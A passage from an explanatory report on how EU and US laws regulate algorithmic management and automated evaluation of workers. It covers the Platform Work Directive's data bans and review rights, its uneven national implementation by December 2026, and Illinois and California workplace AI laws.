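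The July amendments also address an obstacle to finding irrelevant influences. To check whether its software marks down people from one ethnic group, an employer needs to know who belongs to that group, but privacy law restricts such data. The European Union now lets companies process it in exceptional cases where this is "strictly necessary to ensure bias detection and correction", with safeguards. Someone checking the evaluator can therefore have access to a fact that the evaluator itself may not use. The amendments permit such checks but do not require them.

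### The Platform Work Directive

EU law goes further for the about 43 million people who find work through apps. The Platform Work Directive (*Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2024) applies its rules on algorithmic management to both employees and the self-employed.

Several of these rules limit what data the software can use. A platform may not use automated systems to process data about workers' emotional state or private conversations, or to infer their health, disability, ethnicity or union membership. It may not collect data about workers while they are neither working nor offering to work. It may not use personal data to predict whether they will exercise rights such as collective action, so it could not rank riders by how likely they are to strike.

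The ban on inferring illness stops a platform from guessing that a rider who is absent every Friday has a medical condition, whether it would use the guess to give the rider fewer jobs or to help the rider by lowering their target. A rider who wants an allowance made for illness will probably have to ask a person for it.

Other rules require platforms to tell workers which kinds of data their systems evaluate, including customers' ratings. For systems that make or support decisions, platforms must also disclose the main parameters and their relative importance. A courier could then learn that training has a weight of zero. A platform that uses a language model will find it harder to comply, because the model has no list of how much each factor counts.

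The directive also regulates who makes the decision and how workers can challenge it:

- A human being must take any decision to restrict, suspend or close an account, or one that is equally damaging.
- For such decisions, the worker must receive written reasons by the day they take effect.
- The worker can discuss any decision that an automated system took or supported with a contact person who has the training and authority for the task.
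- If the worker asks for a review, the platform must reply in writing within two weeks.
- Reviewers have protection against dismissal or discipline for doing their job, which includes overriding the software.

This would have helped the Uber drivers, who complained that nobody had heard their side. But the platform only has to correct a decision if it infringed the worker's rights. A score that ignores closed bridges might not infringe any, so a reviewer could explain it clearly, reply on time and still leave it unchanged.

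Platforms must also consult workers' representatives before they introduce such systems or change them substantially. If a platform has more than 250 workers in a country, it must also pay the reasonable costs of an expert for the representatives. But consultation is weaker than co-determination, because the platform can go ahead even if the representatives object.

Most of these rights do not yet exist in practice. EU states had to write the directive into national law by 2 December 2026. *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (Stawiska, 2026) reported the next day that all the others had missed it. *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026) names the four as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had met parts of the directive, and about ten other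 states had finished consultations or published plans.

*EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) reports that just before the deadline, eight countries had not published a draft law. One was Germany, although the Bundesrat, which represents its states, had urged the federal government to present a bill (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026, *Employees without Employers*). A directive generally binds private companies only through national law, so a rider in Berlin can't yet rely on this one directly against a platform.

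That rider still has the older rights under the GDPR. In August 2026, according to Simet and Bacciarelli, Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million for dismissing drivers through automated systems. But as Aloisi and De Stefano argue, a system can comply with data protection law and still set unreasonable targets.

### American states

The United States has no comparable federal law on evaluating workers, and state approaches vary. California's warehouse law is the clearest case of a legislature deciding what must count. New York and several other states have since passed similar limits on quotas.

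Since January 2026, Illinois law has required employers to tell workers when they use AI in decisions such as promotion, discipline and dismissal. It also bars them from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, and specifically from using postal codes as a proxy for a protected group. A courier firm there could presumably still use postal codes to allow for traffic when evaluating its couriers.

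In 2025 California's legislature also passed a broader bill, the No Robo Bosses Act. It would have stopped employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers, and from using customer ratings as the main input for employment decisions. The bill would therefore have limited how much ratings could count, a decision most laws leave to employers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that October, saying that its restrictions were too broad and that its notice requirements would apply even to harmless tools.

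The table separates rules that decide whether a fact may or must count from rules about how employers reach and explain their decisions.

| Law | What it settles | What it leaves to disclosure, negotiation or review | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No inferring emotions from biometric data | Documentation, human oversight and notice to workers | Emotion ban in force; the rest from December 2027 |
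| Platform Work Directive | No inferring health, ethnicity or union membership; no data on emotions or private conversations | Weights, reasons, human decisions and review | Four states met the deadline |
| German Works Constitution Act | Nothing specific about which facts count | Monitoring technology and evaluation principles need the works council's agreement | In force |
| California's warehouse law | Time spent on safety compliance counts as productive | Employers must disclose quotas | In force |
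| Illinois' AI employment law | No discriminatory effect; no postal codes as a proxy | Notice that the employer uses AI | In force |
| California's No Robo Bosses Act | Customer ratings could not be the main input | Notice and human involvement | Vetoed in 2025 |

The European Commission is preparing a Quality Jobs Act, whose chapter on algorithmic management would extend protection to ordinary employees. Roxana Mînzatu, an executive vice-president of the Commission, hoped that it would adopt the act in early December 2026. The act would affect many firms. In an October survey of small and medium-sized EU companies that Aloisi and De Stefano cite, 42% already used AI or algorithmic management, and 36% named performance monitoring as a current use.

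Aloisi and De Stefano want the act to require risk assessments, independent human review and the suspension of harmful systems, and to keep employers responsible for software they buy. They also want collective bargaining over whether and how employers introduce such systems, because workers who hear about a system shortly before it is installed have no real influence. Most of these proposals concern who takes part in a decision and who is responsible for it. The main exceptions are proposed bans on intrusive surveillance and on monitoring union activity, which would prevent employers from collecting some information whatever the parties agreed.
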